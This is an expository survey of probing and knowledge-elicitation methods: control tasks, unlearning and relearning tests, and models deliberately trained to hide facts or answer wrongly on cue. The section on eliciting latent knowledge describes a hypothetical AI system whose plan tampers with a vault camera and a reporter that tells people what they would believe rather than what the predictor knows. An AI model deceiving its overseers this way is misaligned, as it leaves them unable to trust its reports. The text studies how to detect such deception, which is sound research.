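Comparing a trained network with an untrained one has a limitation, because the untrained network may not keep the input readable in the same form. Training on text might arrange the representations of numbers along a line by size, so that a linear probe can add them. In an untrained network, "34" and "35" would have unrelated vectors, and the same linear probe would fail on new pairs. A gap between the two networks therefore shows only that training made the answer easier to extract, since the trained network might never have added anything.

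The lack of a gap between trained and untrained networks also doesn't show that the trained network learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's trained word vectors and compared it with ELMo's second layer. With one-hidden-layer probes, the untrained version scored 97.1% on real tags and the second layer 97.0%. But the same probes got about 95.5% of the random tags right on the untrained version and 88.2% on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer can't rely as much on word identity, so they must be using something that ELMo learned. That is plausible, but it assumes that a probe uses word identity on the real task about as much as it can on the control.

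### When the two controls disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where the same decoder came out worst when judged by random labels and best when judged by a random network. They were testing a new kind of decoder on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They left GPT-2's weights fixed and placed a prefix of 200 trainable vectors in front of the input. The input was a sentence followed by the word in question, and GPT-2 itself had to produce the tag as its next symbol. Li and colleagues compared this prefix with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. Accuracies are in percent:

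| Decoder | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained network, the prefix had the lowest selectivity of the three decoders, about 20 points compared with 41 for the linear probe, so it was the worst by that measure. But on the untrained network, it did barely better than always guessing the most common tag. It therefore seemed unable to learn the task by itself, which made it look like the best decoder.

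Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. All three decoders did much worse on random tags when the network was untrained. People had assumed that control accuracy measured the probe alone, because a network can't have encoded random tags, and Li and colleagues trace the conflict to this assumption.

The objection is correct, but it affects some uses of selectivity more than others. A probe still has to memorise random tags, because no network could have supplied them, but to do so it has to recognise each word, and some representations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers, and their conclusion attributes a probe's performance to the probe and the representation together. A difference in selectivity between two networks may therefore only mean that words are easier to recognise in one of them. A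 comparison of two probes on the same representation is affected less, because it still shows how much each could have memorised from that representation.

The table also gives a reason to distrust the prefix's low score on the untrained network. An ordinary probe is separate from the network, so the experimenter can swap in a random network without changing the probe. The prefix works by steering GPT-2's own computation. With random weights, GPT-2 has no useful computation to steer, so the swap damages the decoder along with the representation. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random network may hinder the prefix from learning. If so, its failure there is little evidence of what it could learn with the trained GPT-2, where it memorised nearly three-quarters of the random tags. Fine-tuning would have the same problem. If a randomly initialised network fails to learn a task from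 a few examples, that doesn't show that a trained network already knew the task, because the trained network might simply learn faster.

For ordinary probes, the two controls give quite consistent results. On the untrained GPT-2, the probe with hidden layers got 47.9% of the real tags right and 45.7% of the tags assigned to words at random. The small gap suggests that most of what it learned there was a memorised mapping from words to tags. Zhang and Bowman had given the same explanation for their untrained LSTM.

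### Changing what the data mean

Neither of these controls works well for a probe that applies a real rule to a record of the input. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for such probes in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs make a robot step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers on a grid. They trained a language model with 350 million weights from scratch on 500,000 examples, each made up of five starting grids, the five grids that resulted from running a program, and then the program itself. The examples never showed the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of starting and final grids.

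Jin and Rinard then recorded the model's representations as it wrote each program and trained probes to predict the robot's situation after each step: which way it faced, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. For a probe with one hidden layer, the geometric mean of the accuracies on these three features was 79.1%. The model might have been tracking the robot, or it might have kept only a record of the starting grid and the commands so far, while the probe learned to run the program. Random labels can't distinguish these possibilities because they would remove the connection between commands and states, so a probe that had learned to run programs would fail along with every other probe.

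Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean while keeping the programs and the model's representations the same. In one version, "turn right" and "turn left" swapped meanings. In another, which they called adversarial, all five commands got new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "pick up marker" turned it right. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new rules, then trained new probes to predict the resulting robot positions from the original representations. If the representations contain only a record of commands, probes should predict the new positions as well as the original ones. The original positions should be easier to predict if the model tracks the robot under the original rules.

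The one-hidden-layer probe scored higher on the original states (79.1%) than with left and right swapped (76.7%) or under the adversarial rules (66.7%). In the second half of the model's training, the gap between the original and adversarial scores grew as the model got better at writing correct programs. The control also corrected a misleading result from early in training, when probes scored well because the model kept writing the same few programs. At one point it answered every request with nine commands to pick up a marker. Probes could learn the outcomes of so few programs under any rules, and the original rules' advantage over swapped turns disappeared.

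The model was never trained on the adversarial rules, so to score 66.7% the probe had to do a substantial part of the computation itself, either by running the programs or by converting the robot's original states into the new ones. When the probe had two hidden layers, the gap between original and adversarial scores shrank from 12.4 points to 6.2, presumably because stronger probes are better at doing this computation themselves.

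In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) criticised their earlier experiment. When the model wrote its programs, its input included the final grids produced under the original rules. The input therefore contained hints about where the robot would end up under those rules, but none about the alternatives. The adversarial rules were also harder. The two marker commands originally left the robot's position and direction unchanged, but under the adversarial rules they turned it, so a probe had more to track. Either problem could explain the fall in accuracy.

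They repaired the experiment with the help of a formal argument. Let M be the true rules and M′ the changed ones, and let acc(A, B) be a probe's accuracy when the network has trained on text from rules A and the probe has trained and been scored on states from rules B. What we would like to know is how much the network's training on the true rules contributes:

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Like the example of the WHO founded in 1949, this compares the actual network with one that would have existed if its training text had been different. It requires training a second network, which is very expensive for large models. Changing only the probe's task is much cheaper and gives

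acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

If acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), the difference that takes less compute is no larger than the one we want, so if the first is positive, the second is too. Jin and Rinard also require acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), which means the changed rules are no harder than the original ones when the network has trained on the rules being probed. Together, the two conditions ensure that the conclusion doesn't depend on which set of rules counts as the original.

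Checking these conditions directly requires training the second network, so Jin and Rinard chose rules that satisfy them by symmetry. They permuted only the two turns and the forward step. If programs use these commands equally often, training a network under the new rules poses the same problem with the names exchanged. They also gave the model randomly generated programs and replaced the final grids with copies of the starting ones, which removed the hints.

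All three kinds of probe still scored higher under the original rules. For program lengths seen in training, the one-hidden-layer probe scored about 48%, roughly 12 points above its score under the changed rules. For shorter and longer programs, it scored about 52%, but this was only around 4 points above its score under the changed rules. The higher score therefore came with less evidence that the network had contributed anything, which is a good reason not to rank representations by probe accuracy alone.

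When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the advantage was no longer distinguishable from noise. They attribute this to the similarity of the original and swapped labels, since the swap usually just reflects the robot's path, and a probe can easily undo a reflection. The adding probe shows why such a failure is inconclusive. If a network stores 34 and 51 but never adds them, a linear probe can learn their difference as easily as their sum, so the control correctly finds no advantage for addition. But the control also finds no advantage if the network does add them and keeps the original numbers, because the probe can still learn both. Jin and Rinard therefore count one positive result from a valid set of changed rules as sufficient evidence for the hypothesis, and don't count a negative result against it.

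Changing the meanings is the best of the three controls for detecting computation by the probe, but it needs data whose rules the experimenter knows and can change. Jin and Rinard doubt that it works for parts of speech, because nobody can say what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Arbitrary facts such as birth decades have no rule to change, and reassigning the decades among people at random would just create a control task.

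### Leaving the network out

Probes can also succeed because of how the experimenter chose the examples. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines this problem in attempts to detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training and its test scores no longer measure ability. Some researchers train a probe to separate texts the model has probably seen from texts it hasn't. If the probe succeeds on texts left out of its own training, they conclude that the model's representations contain information about whether it has seen a text.

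A widely used dataset for this, WikiMIA, takes the first group from Wikipedia articles written before the model's training data ended and the second from later ones, so the groups differ in topic and vocabulary regardless of what the model has memorized. Braun built a baseline from word vectors, statistics from an unrelated language model, and text features such as length, the share of digits and short sequences of letters. This baseline classified 86% of WikiMIA correctly without running the model under study on the texts, compared with 50% for guessing. On texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus, the same approach scored between 49% and 52%.

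A probe on WikiMIA would have high selectivity, which is Hewitt and Liang's standard, because with random labels for each text it would do no better than chance on new texts. Yet the probe might only be detecting whether an article is about recent events. Braun's baseline serves the same purpose as the names-only decoder in the invented birth-decade example.

Braun found that subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can give badly misleading results. In simulations with no contamination, Braun gave the baseline more features while keeping the number of texts the same. The larger baselines learned less well from the limited data, so their accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe's apparent advantage grew. The procedure wrongly reported contamination in 3% of runs when the baseline had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200.

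Braun instead looks at how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out any constant baseline, and corrects for the changes that surface features cause by themselves. But the correction is itself an estimate. In one test on a model that had seen half of a benchmark during training, an apparent detection had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after allowing for uncertainty in the correction. Braun reports no contamination in any of the comparisons and leaves open whether models carry a readable trace of familiarity.

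That last test does show a better way to remove surface differences. The model's trainers chose at random which test questions to include, so the included and excluded questions differed only by chance, and the text baseline scored about 51%. Where experimenters control the model's training, random assignment is much safer than trying to list every feature a probe might exploit. Without that control, a surface baseline covers only the features someone thought to include and the rules its classifier could learn from them.

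### What passing each control rules out

A probe passes the random-label control if it does poorly on random labels. It passes the other controls if it does clearly better on the trained network than on a random one, clearly better with the original rules than with changed ones, or clearly better than a baseline that has only the text. For each result, the table lists the explanations, other than the probe reading the network, that can't fully account for the probe's success.

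| Control passed | Memorising | Computing | Answer brought by the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Yes, if control accuracy is close to chance | No | No |
| Untrained network | Only if it preserves the input in an equally usable form | Only if it preserves the input in an equally usable form | No |
| Changed meanings | Yes, if the new rules are no harder | Yes, if the new rules are no harder | No |
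| Text alone | Only what the baseline could also memorise | Only what the baseline could also compute | Only if the baseline has the same knowledge |

The condition in the first row is hard to meet. Hewitt and Liang's most selective probe, a linear one with restricted weights, still got 64% of the random tags right. Combining controls helps, because a probe that has low control accuracy and also beats a strong text baseline has passed tests for both memorising and computing.

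The last column is the weakest. Suppose a language model recognises Marie Curie from a representation and supplies her birth decade itself. It would fail on random decades for new people, might fail on an untrained network, whose representations it can't interpret, and would also beat a small classifier that sees only her name. It could therefore pass all three controls without reading any birth decades from the network. An experimenter would catch this only by giving the same language model the name as ordinary text.

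## Testing on facts that the training facts cannot teach

To rule out memorising, experimenters usually set some items aside at random and score the decoder only on those. This works if the items are unrelated, but often they aren't. Test items can repeat training items, as most words in Hewitt and Liang's test sentences did. Answers can also cluster. If most people in a dataset have French as their native language, a decoder can learn to output "French" without using the representation. And a rule may connect the training items with the test items, as first names did with birth decades in the invented example. Any of these can raise the score on held-out items even if the network has no knowledge of them. Experimenters therefore need to choose test items that the training items can't help with, and then check their choice.

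### Splits that share no words

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) avoided recurring items by testing probes on words that were absent from the training set. They asked several open language models how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". The models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Datta and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer to predict the count from the models' representations. They used 70% of the words for training and divided the rest between a development set and a test set. Probes reading the representation at the end of the word were over 80% accurate in most layers.

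Datta and colleagues argue that control tasks don't apply to this experiment, and in a narrow sense they are right. If every word had a random count and no test word occurred in training, any probe would score at chance, however much it could memorise, so selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. Keeping test words out of training already controls for memorisation, which is the purpose of random labels.

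Their other argument is that a probe can't work out the letters of an unfamiliar word fragment from the network's input. A language model receives each fragment as an identifying number, and the number for "tion" contains no information about its spelling. The network therefore has to learn spellings from text, as nearly arbitrary facts. When the researchers kept the training and test fragments separate, as they had with words, probes on one model were over 90% accurate in the early layers, which is good evidence that the network had learned how its fragments are spelled.

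The 80% result is weaker evidence for the claim that models often "compute the correct answer internally". If the representation records which letters a fragment contains, a linear probe can count the i's itself, just as the earlier probe added 34 and 51. Splitting the data by word also allows "banana" in the training set and "bananas" in the test set. Since long words tend to contain more of any given letter, a probe that read only a word's length would beat chance. A baseline given the length and the fragments would show how much of the 80% comes from these shortcuts.

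### Regularities in the training facts

Researchers had assumed that a probe couldn't learn the test facts from the training facts if the two sets were about different people and places. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, shouldn't help it guess where John Donne was born. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested this assumption on LAMA, a benchmark of about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth or official language. Each fact is a sentence with a gap that the language model BERT has to fill. BERT got 31.1% right when people wrote the sentences by hand. Since nobody had trained anything on such facts for this test, earlier researchers took the score as a lower bound on what BERT knew.

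Others had tried to raise this bound by searching for better prompts. AutoPrompt searches for words to place around the name, using 1,000 facts for each relation that don't appear in LAMA. The prompts are mostly gibberish, but they raised accuracy to 42.2%. Zhong and colleagues replaced the words with trainable vectors, without changing BERT's weights, and reached 48.6%.

They then measured how many of these facts one could predict from the training facts without a language model. Always giving the most common answer for a relation was right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that counts which words in a name go with which answers was right 24.6% of the time. It had apparently learned to answer "FIFA" for names containing "football" and "Chevrolet" for names containing "Chevrolet", such as the Chevrolet Impala. It was right about 60% of the time on those two relations, membership and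 manufacturer.

Next they optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. On a slightly smaller test set, their trained vectors scored 19.9% with the random network and 50.8% with the real one. Nearly all the successes on the random network came from giving the most common answer. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but this does not rule out that it learns from the training facts. With the real BERT, it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. One of these prompts made BERT answer "bishop" for the position held by every person in the test. As with Li and colleagues' prefix, failure on a random network shows little about what the method can learn.

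Zhong and colleagues got more out of dividing the test facts into two groups. They called a fact easy if at least one of three predictors had got it right from the training facts. The predictors were the word-counting classifier and two copies of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned after randomising either all the weights or just the word vectors. The remaining facts were hard. Accuracies are in percent:

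| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Trained vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten sentences by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent discoveries probably came from its training facts. The trained vectors gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence of unlocking but not conclusive, because a hard fact may be predictable in a way that the three predictors missed. For example, only the trained vectors led BERT to output "Oslo" as the city where Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister, had worked. BERT may have stored this fact, or it may have associated his name with Norway, while training had tuned the vectors to elicit a large city.

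Results for single relations are consistent with this. For record labels, the trained vectors raised accuracy from 9.6% to 45.5%, but they also scored 37.5% on a random network by naming the same label every time. For places of birth, where the training facts teach very little, the handwritten sentence scored 21.1% and the trained vectors 20.6%.

One way to avoid the problem is to skip training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model reproduces it in any suitable context, for example after reading the original text up to the point where the answer appears. However, the preceding text may itself reveal the answer.

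### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger applied the same reasoning to fine-tuning, as a practical substitute for comparing worlds where a fact is different. They took facts that a model knew, used an unlearning method to suppress them all, retrained the model on the right answers to 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had only made the model less likely to give answers it still knew, retraining on the 628 facts might also bring back the 157. If unlearning had removed the facts, the 628 answers would not help the model with the 157, provided that the facts were independent.

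Deeb and Roger put most of their work into finding such facts. Their first dataset consists of questions about the years of twentieth-century events. For the second, they sorted the subjects of a general exam benchmark into ten groups with little in common and used different groups for retraining and testing. For the third, they took WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and removed questions that test a skill and questions too similar to one another, which left 785 of 3,260. For the fourth, they gave random birth years to invented people. No model could already know these years, so they first had to teach them by fine-tuning.

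They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Gradient difference increases the model's error on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text. RMU, mentioned earlier, disturbs the model's representations. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a removed fact should be missing in every format.

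They retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then scored each method by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts by the original's. For facts from pretraining, which is the initial training on large amounts of text, this ratio was at least 88% for every method. More aggressive unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the years.

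The ratio does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original model gets 70% of four-option questions right and the retrained one gets 61.6%, a ratio of 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores shows that the retrained model has recovered 36.6 points out of 45, or 81%. Most of the knowledge was still there, but more was lost than the 88% ratio suggests.

For the invented birthdays, the ratio was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, but it stayed high with RMU. A model that only guessed would have a ratio of at least 25%, so the first two methods left little that retraining could recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. They conclude that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

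*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that process images as well as text. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, knowledge from pretraining faded more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the weights from before fine-tuning lack the fine-tuned facts but keep everything else, so unlearning can succeed by moving back towards them. For facts from pretraining there may be no such weights, and under the paper's assumptions, forgetting these facts always means losing some other knowledge.

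The birthday result is fragile, though. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and retraining then failed to recover the information for two of the three methods. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, since their birthdays contradicted one another. This is a good reason to check even randomly generated datasets for repeated items.

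### The model that never learned the facts

A retrained model can get a test question right for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge. It may have become better at multiple-choice questions, learned that wrong options tend to look odd, or used a clue from the training facts. To measure these effects, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and retrained it in the same way. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, or about 49 of 157 questions, where guessing would get 39. They tried six learning rates and six stopping points and kept the best score, so luck could account for most of the difference.

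This control is decisive because the never-taught model differs from the taught one only in what we want to measure. Unlike a network with random weights, it can process the questions, has the same general knowledge as the taught model and should learn from examples about as well. If it scores near chance and the unlearned model scores far above it, the difference must come from what the unlearned model learned earlier and retained. The control also tests the assumption behind the earlier information-theoretic argument, that the training answers carry no information about the test answers. A near-chance score shows that this decoder couldn't use any such information, though it doesn't prove that no decoder could.

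Deeb and Roger also tested the method on facts that they knew were present, because a low score for the never-taught model would mean little if the method gave low scores to everything. They taught a model the invented birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze that half, so that it kept what it had learned, and trained the second half to stop giving some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy was then 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the rest of them to 83%, about the same as for birthdays that it had never hidden.

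This was meant to be a difficult case, since the model had to hide particular people's birthdays and couldn't simply refuse to discuss birthdays at all. But it took an extensive search and repeated attempts to produce such a model, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result applies to more natural examples. (The next section covers models built to hide a skill.)

The most important result, the 88%, lacks this control, because Llama 3 was pretrained on text about real twentieth-century events and there is no otherwise identical Llama 3 that wasn't. Whether the test facts are independent of the training facts therefore depends on how well the researchers chose the questions. One question is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. It's hard to see how the dates of 628 other events would help with that, so leakage between facts probably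 explains little of the recovery. But this is a judgement based on the questions, and nobody has measured the leakage.

Such judgements can be wrong, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found with another set of invented facts in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They turned TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 fictional authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained a model called Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft had released Phi-1.5 before anyone wrote TOFU, so the model couldn't have known the answers. Its accuracy on the remaining questions still improved significantly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in the benchmark. One possible source is the ten questions about each author. If some fell on each side of the split, a training question could have helped with a test question about the same person.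 The wording of the options may also have hinted at the right answers. Without this control, an experimenter who retrained an unlearned model on these questions could easily have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

### How quickly a model relearns

In an older approach, experimenters retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to forget and count the training steps or examples it needs to recover its former accuracy. If it recovers quickly, they conclude that the knowledge was still there. Because the training supplies the answers, the only evidence is the speed of recovery. Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for that speed. If a model recovers after 50 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed.

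The speed of relearning can be misleading on its own, as image classifiers show. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes classifiers that researchers had retrained without one category of images. They recognised none of that category at first, but a short relearning procedure raised their accuracy on it to as much as 89% on a standard set of small photographs. The same procedure recovered less from classifiers that had learned the category and then unlearned it with a method called SCRUB. Using the amount recovered to measure hidden knowledge would therefore have given a higher score to the classifiers that had no knowledge of the category.

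*UNO* (2025) makes the comparison directly for networks that generate images. It took networks that had unlearned one class of images and a network retrained without that class, and briefly trained each on 20 examples of the class. With pictures of faces, the unlearned networks recovered 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the retrained one, which suggests that they still held some information about the class. With handwritten digits, they recovered less than a third as much. This isn't evidence of more complete removal, because a network that has only lost information should learn it about as fast as one that never had it. If it learns more slowly, the unlearning method has probably made that kind of learning harder.

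Some unlearning methods, such as the one in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), deliberately slow relearning. For these methods, relearning speed measures how well the model resists retraining, and a model could resist for some time while still holding the facts. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. When they searched a wider range of training settings, they got accuracy as high as with the original model.

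Fast recovery is much more persuasive evidence of surviving knowledge when the training data couldn't have contained the answers. Feng and colleagues cite a test in which a model's score on over a thousand biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the forgotten material. Five examples couldn't have taught the model the hundreds of answers it regained. *BLUR* (2025) reports more systematic tests, in which training on text that lacked the answers always reversed some of the unlearning, and reversed more when the text overlapped more with the forgotten material. This could be because related text is better at undoing suppression, but such text is also more likely to contain clues to the answers, so the largest effects are the hardest to interpret.

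### Comparisons with models trained without the data

The best baseline for real facts would be a model whose developers had removed those facts from its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters pretraining data in this way to build tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight language models, which anyone can download and retrain. A filtered model can also serve as a control that was never taught the facts. An experimenter could retrain a filtered model and an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and test both on the rest. If the unlearned model scored 60% and the filtered one 30%, the 30-point difference would estimate how much the unlearned model retained from pretraining, without anyone having to judge which facts are independent.

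Such a comparison depends on how accurate the filter is. If the filter misses some passages, the filtered model knows some of the facts, and the difference is too small. If it removes too much, the model also lacks the background needed to understand the questions, and the difference is too large. Pretraining a second model is also expensive, so most researchers have compared models at the fine-tuning stage, where training another model without the data costs little.

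*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with a version retrained without the questions to be forgotten. The unlearned models got many of these questions wrong when the options were in their original order, but answered 25% of those correctly in every other order tested. The retrained model did the same for 6%, so only the remaining 19 percentage points suggest hidden knowledge from training on those questions. At the two larger learning rates, every unlearning method produced models that recovered answers this way more often than the retrained model did.

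The experiment also avoids an objection to retraining, because reordering the options changes no weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so produces a new model, which leaves open what the original could do. The objection has limited force against Deeb and Roger, who want to know whether the weights contained the facts. If a never-taught model gains nothing from the same retraining, the answers must have been in the weights beforehand. The objection matters more to someone who wants to know what ordinary users could get out of the model without retraining it.

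### Where the method fails

Facts that retraining doesn't recover may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger give the example of a model that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining that model on 628 facts would not recover the other 157. The low ratios for invented birthdays are therefore weaker evidence than the high ones for real events.

The test format also affects the result. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models on biology questions. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, but often didn't when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, particularly for an unlearning method called NPO. A model may be able to recognise an answer among four options when it can't produce it. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing,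 so their 88% applies to choosing between answers, and recovery might be lower if the model had to write them.

Real facts also tend to be connected. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) studies cases where a model can reconstruct a forgotten fact from a chain of others. For example, a model that stores who someone's father was and who the father's mother was can derive the grandmother's name without storing it as a separate fact. Retraining might then recover the answer by making the model better at combining the facts it still stores. This would still count as unlocking knowledge, since the information would come from the weights, but it wouldn't show that the unlearning method had failed to remove the fact itself.

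Skills are the hardest case. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if the goal were to unlearn programming, it would be hard to find two sets of problems where practice on one didn't help with the other. They removed the skill-based questions from WMDP for the same reason. A never-taught model would still be a useful comparison, but it would no longer score near chance, because it would learn the skill from the training problems. Suppose the never-taught model reached 70% and the unlearned model reached 75%. The unlearned model might have kept the whole skill and been held back by the test's difficulty, or it might have kept only a slight head start.

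## Experiments on models whose knowledge was planted

Nobody can check whether a decoder is right about what an ordinary language model knows, because there is no independent record of that knowledge. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting knowledge in a model themselves, or by training a model to hide an ability they have already measured. Deeb and Roger, for example, taught a model invented birthdays and then trained it to withhold some of them. These experiments can also include cases that people couldn't check outside the laboratory, where a decoder's errors could go unnoticed.

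### Translating the model's knowledge or predicting a human's answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system evaluates many plans this way and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training a reporter, a decoder that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

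People have to supply the training answers, so the reporter can only train on scenes that people understand. These can include obvious attempts at tampering. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these scenes right. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the scene into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond. A human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

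The two reporters have the same training loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would produce. The reporters' answers differ only when a plan fools the people watching. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. The simulator is a general decoder that computes its answers from a record of the input, like the probe that added 34 and 51. That probe's sums were correct, but the simulator gives wrong answers in exactly the cases where people need the predictor's knowledge.

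Testing a reporter on similar held-out scenes can't show whether it is the translator or the simulator. Suppose people can judge 10,000 scenes with certainty, and an experimenter trains a reporter on 9,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. Either reporter would score 100%. Splitting the scenes so that no thief, room or trick appears in both sets wouldn't help, because the simulator has learned a rule that works on new scenes. Nor would it help if the diamond's location in one scene revealed nothing about its location in the next, because the simulator has the footage of the next scene too. Only scenes that people misjudge could separate the two reporters, and nobody can supply the right answers for those. If a few such scenes get into the training set with wrong labels, the simulator will reproduce the mistakes, and training will favour it over the translator.

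One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without reporting any of the predictor's knowledge.

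Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy can't choose between two systems that perform equally well, and one of them may be simulating the evaluator. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can score its answers about those measurements, but not its answers about sunshine, because they have no record of it. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a system is to simulate the evaluator, and it doesn't cover strategies that also examine a system's internal states. We need experiments to find out how often a decoder learns the wrong rule in practice.

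### Models trained to make mistakes on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. The training answer was correct when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 95 as the sum of 34 and 51 and rejects 85.

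Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob. The model's output agrees with the truth on Alice's prompts, so a probe that does well on them may be tracking either one. The same ambiguity arose with the two reporters, except that there the misleading rule predicted a person's opinion instead of the model's output. On Bob's prompts the output differs from the truth, and the experimenters know the truth, so they can tell which rule the probe has learned. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the difficulty of a sum by the size of its smaller number.

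The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. From this, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers. In the demanding test, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of prompts, one ending in each of the two possible answers. It reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. When the probes could train on questions of all difficulties, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

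The results for single sets of questions varied a good deal. These are the shares that the best method recovered in the demanding test:

| Question | Bob says yes if | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | it lies east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Is this sum correct? | its first digit is one too high | 81% |
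| Is this the answer to the science question? | it appears in the accompanying text | 40% |

The models had hardly learned Bob's mistakes on questions about regional capitals. The floor there was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so the share recovered means very little.

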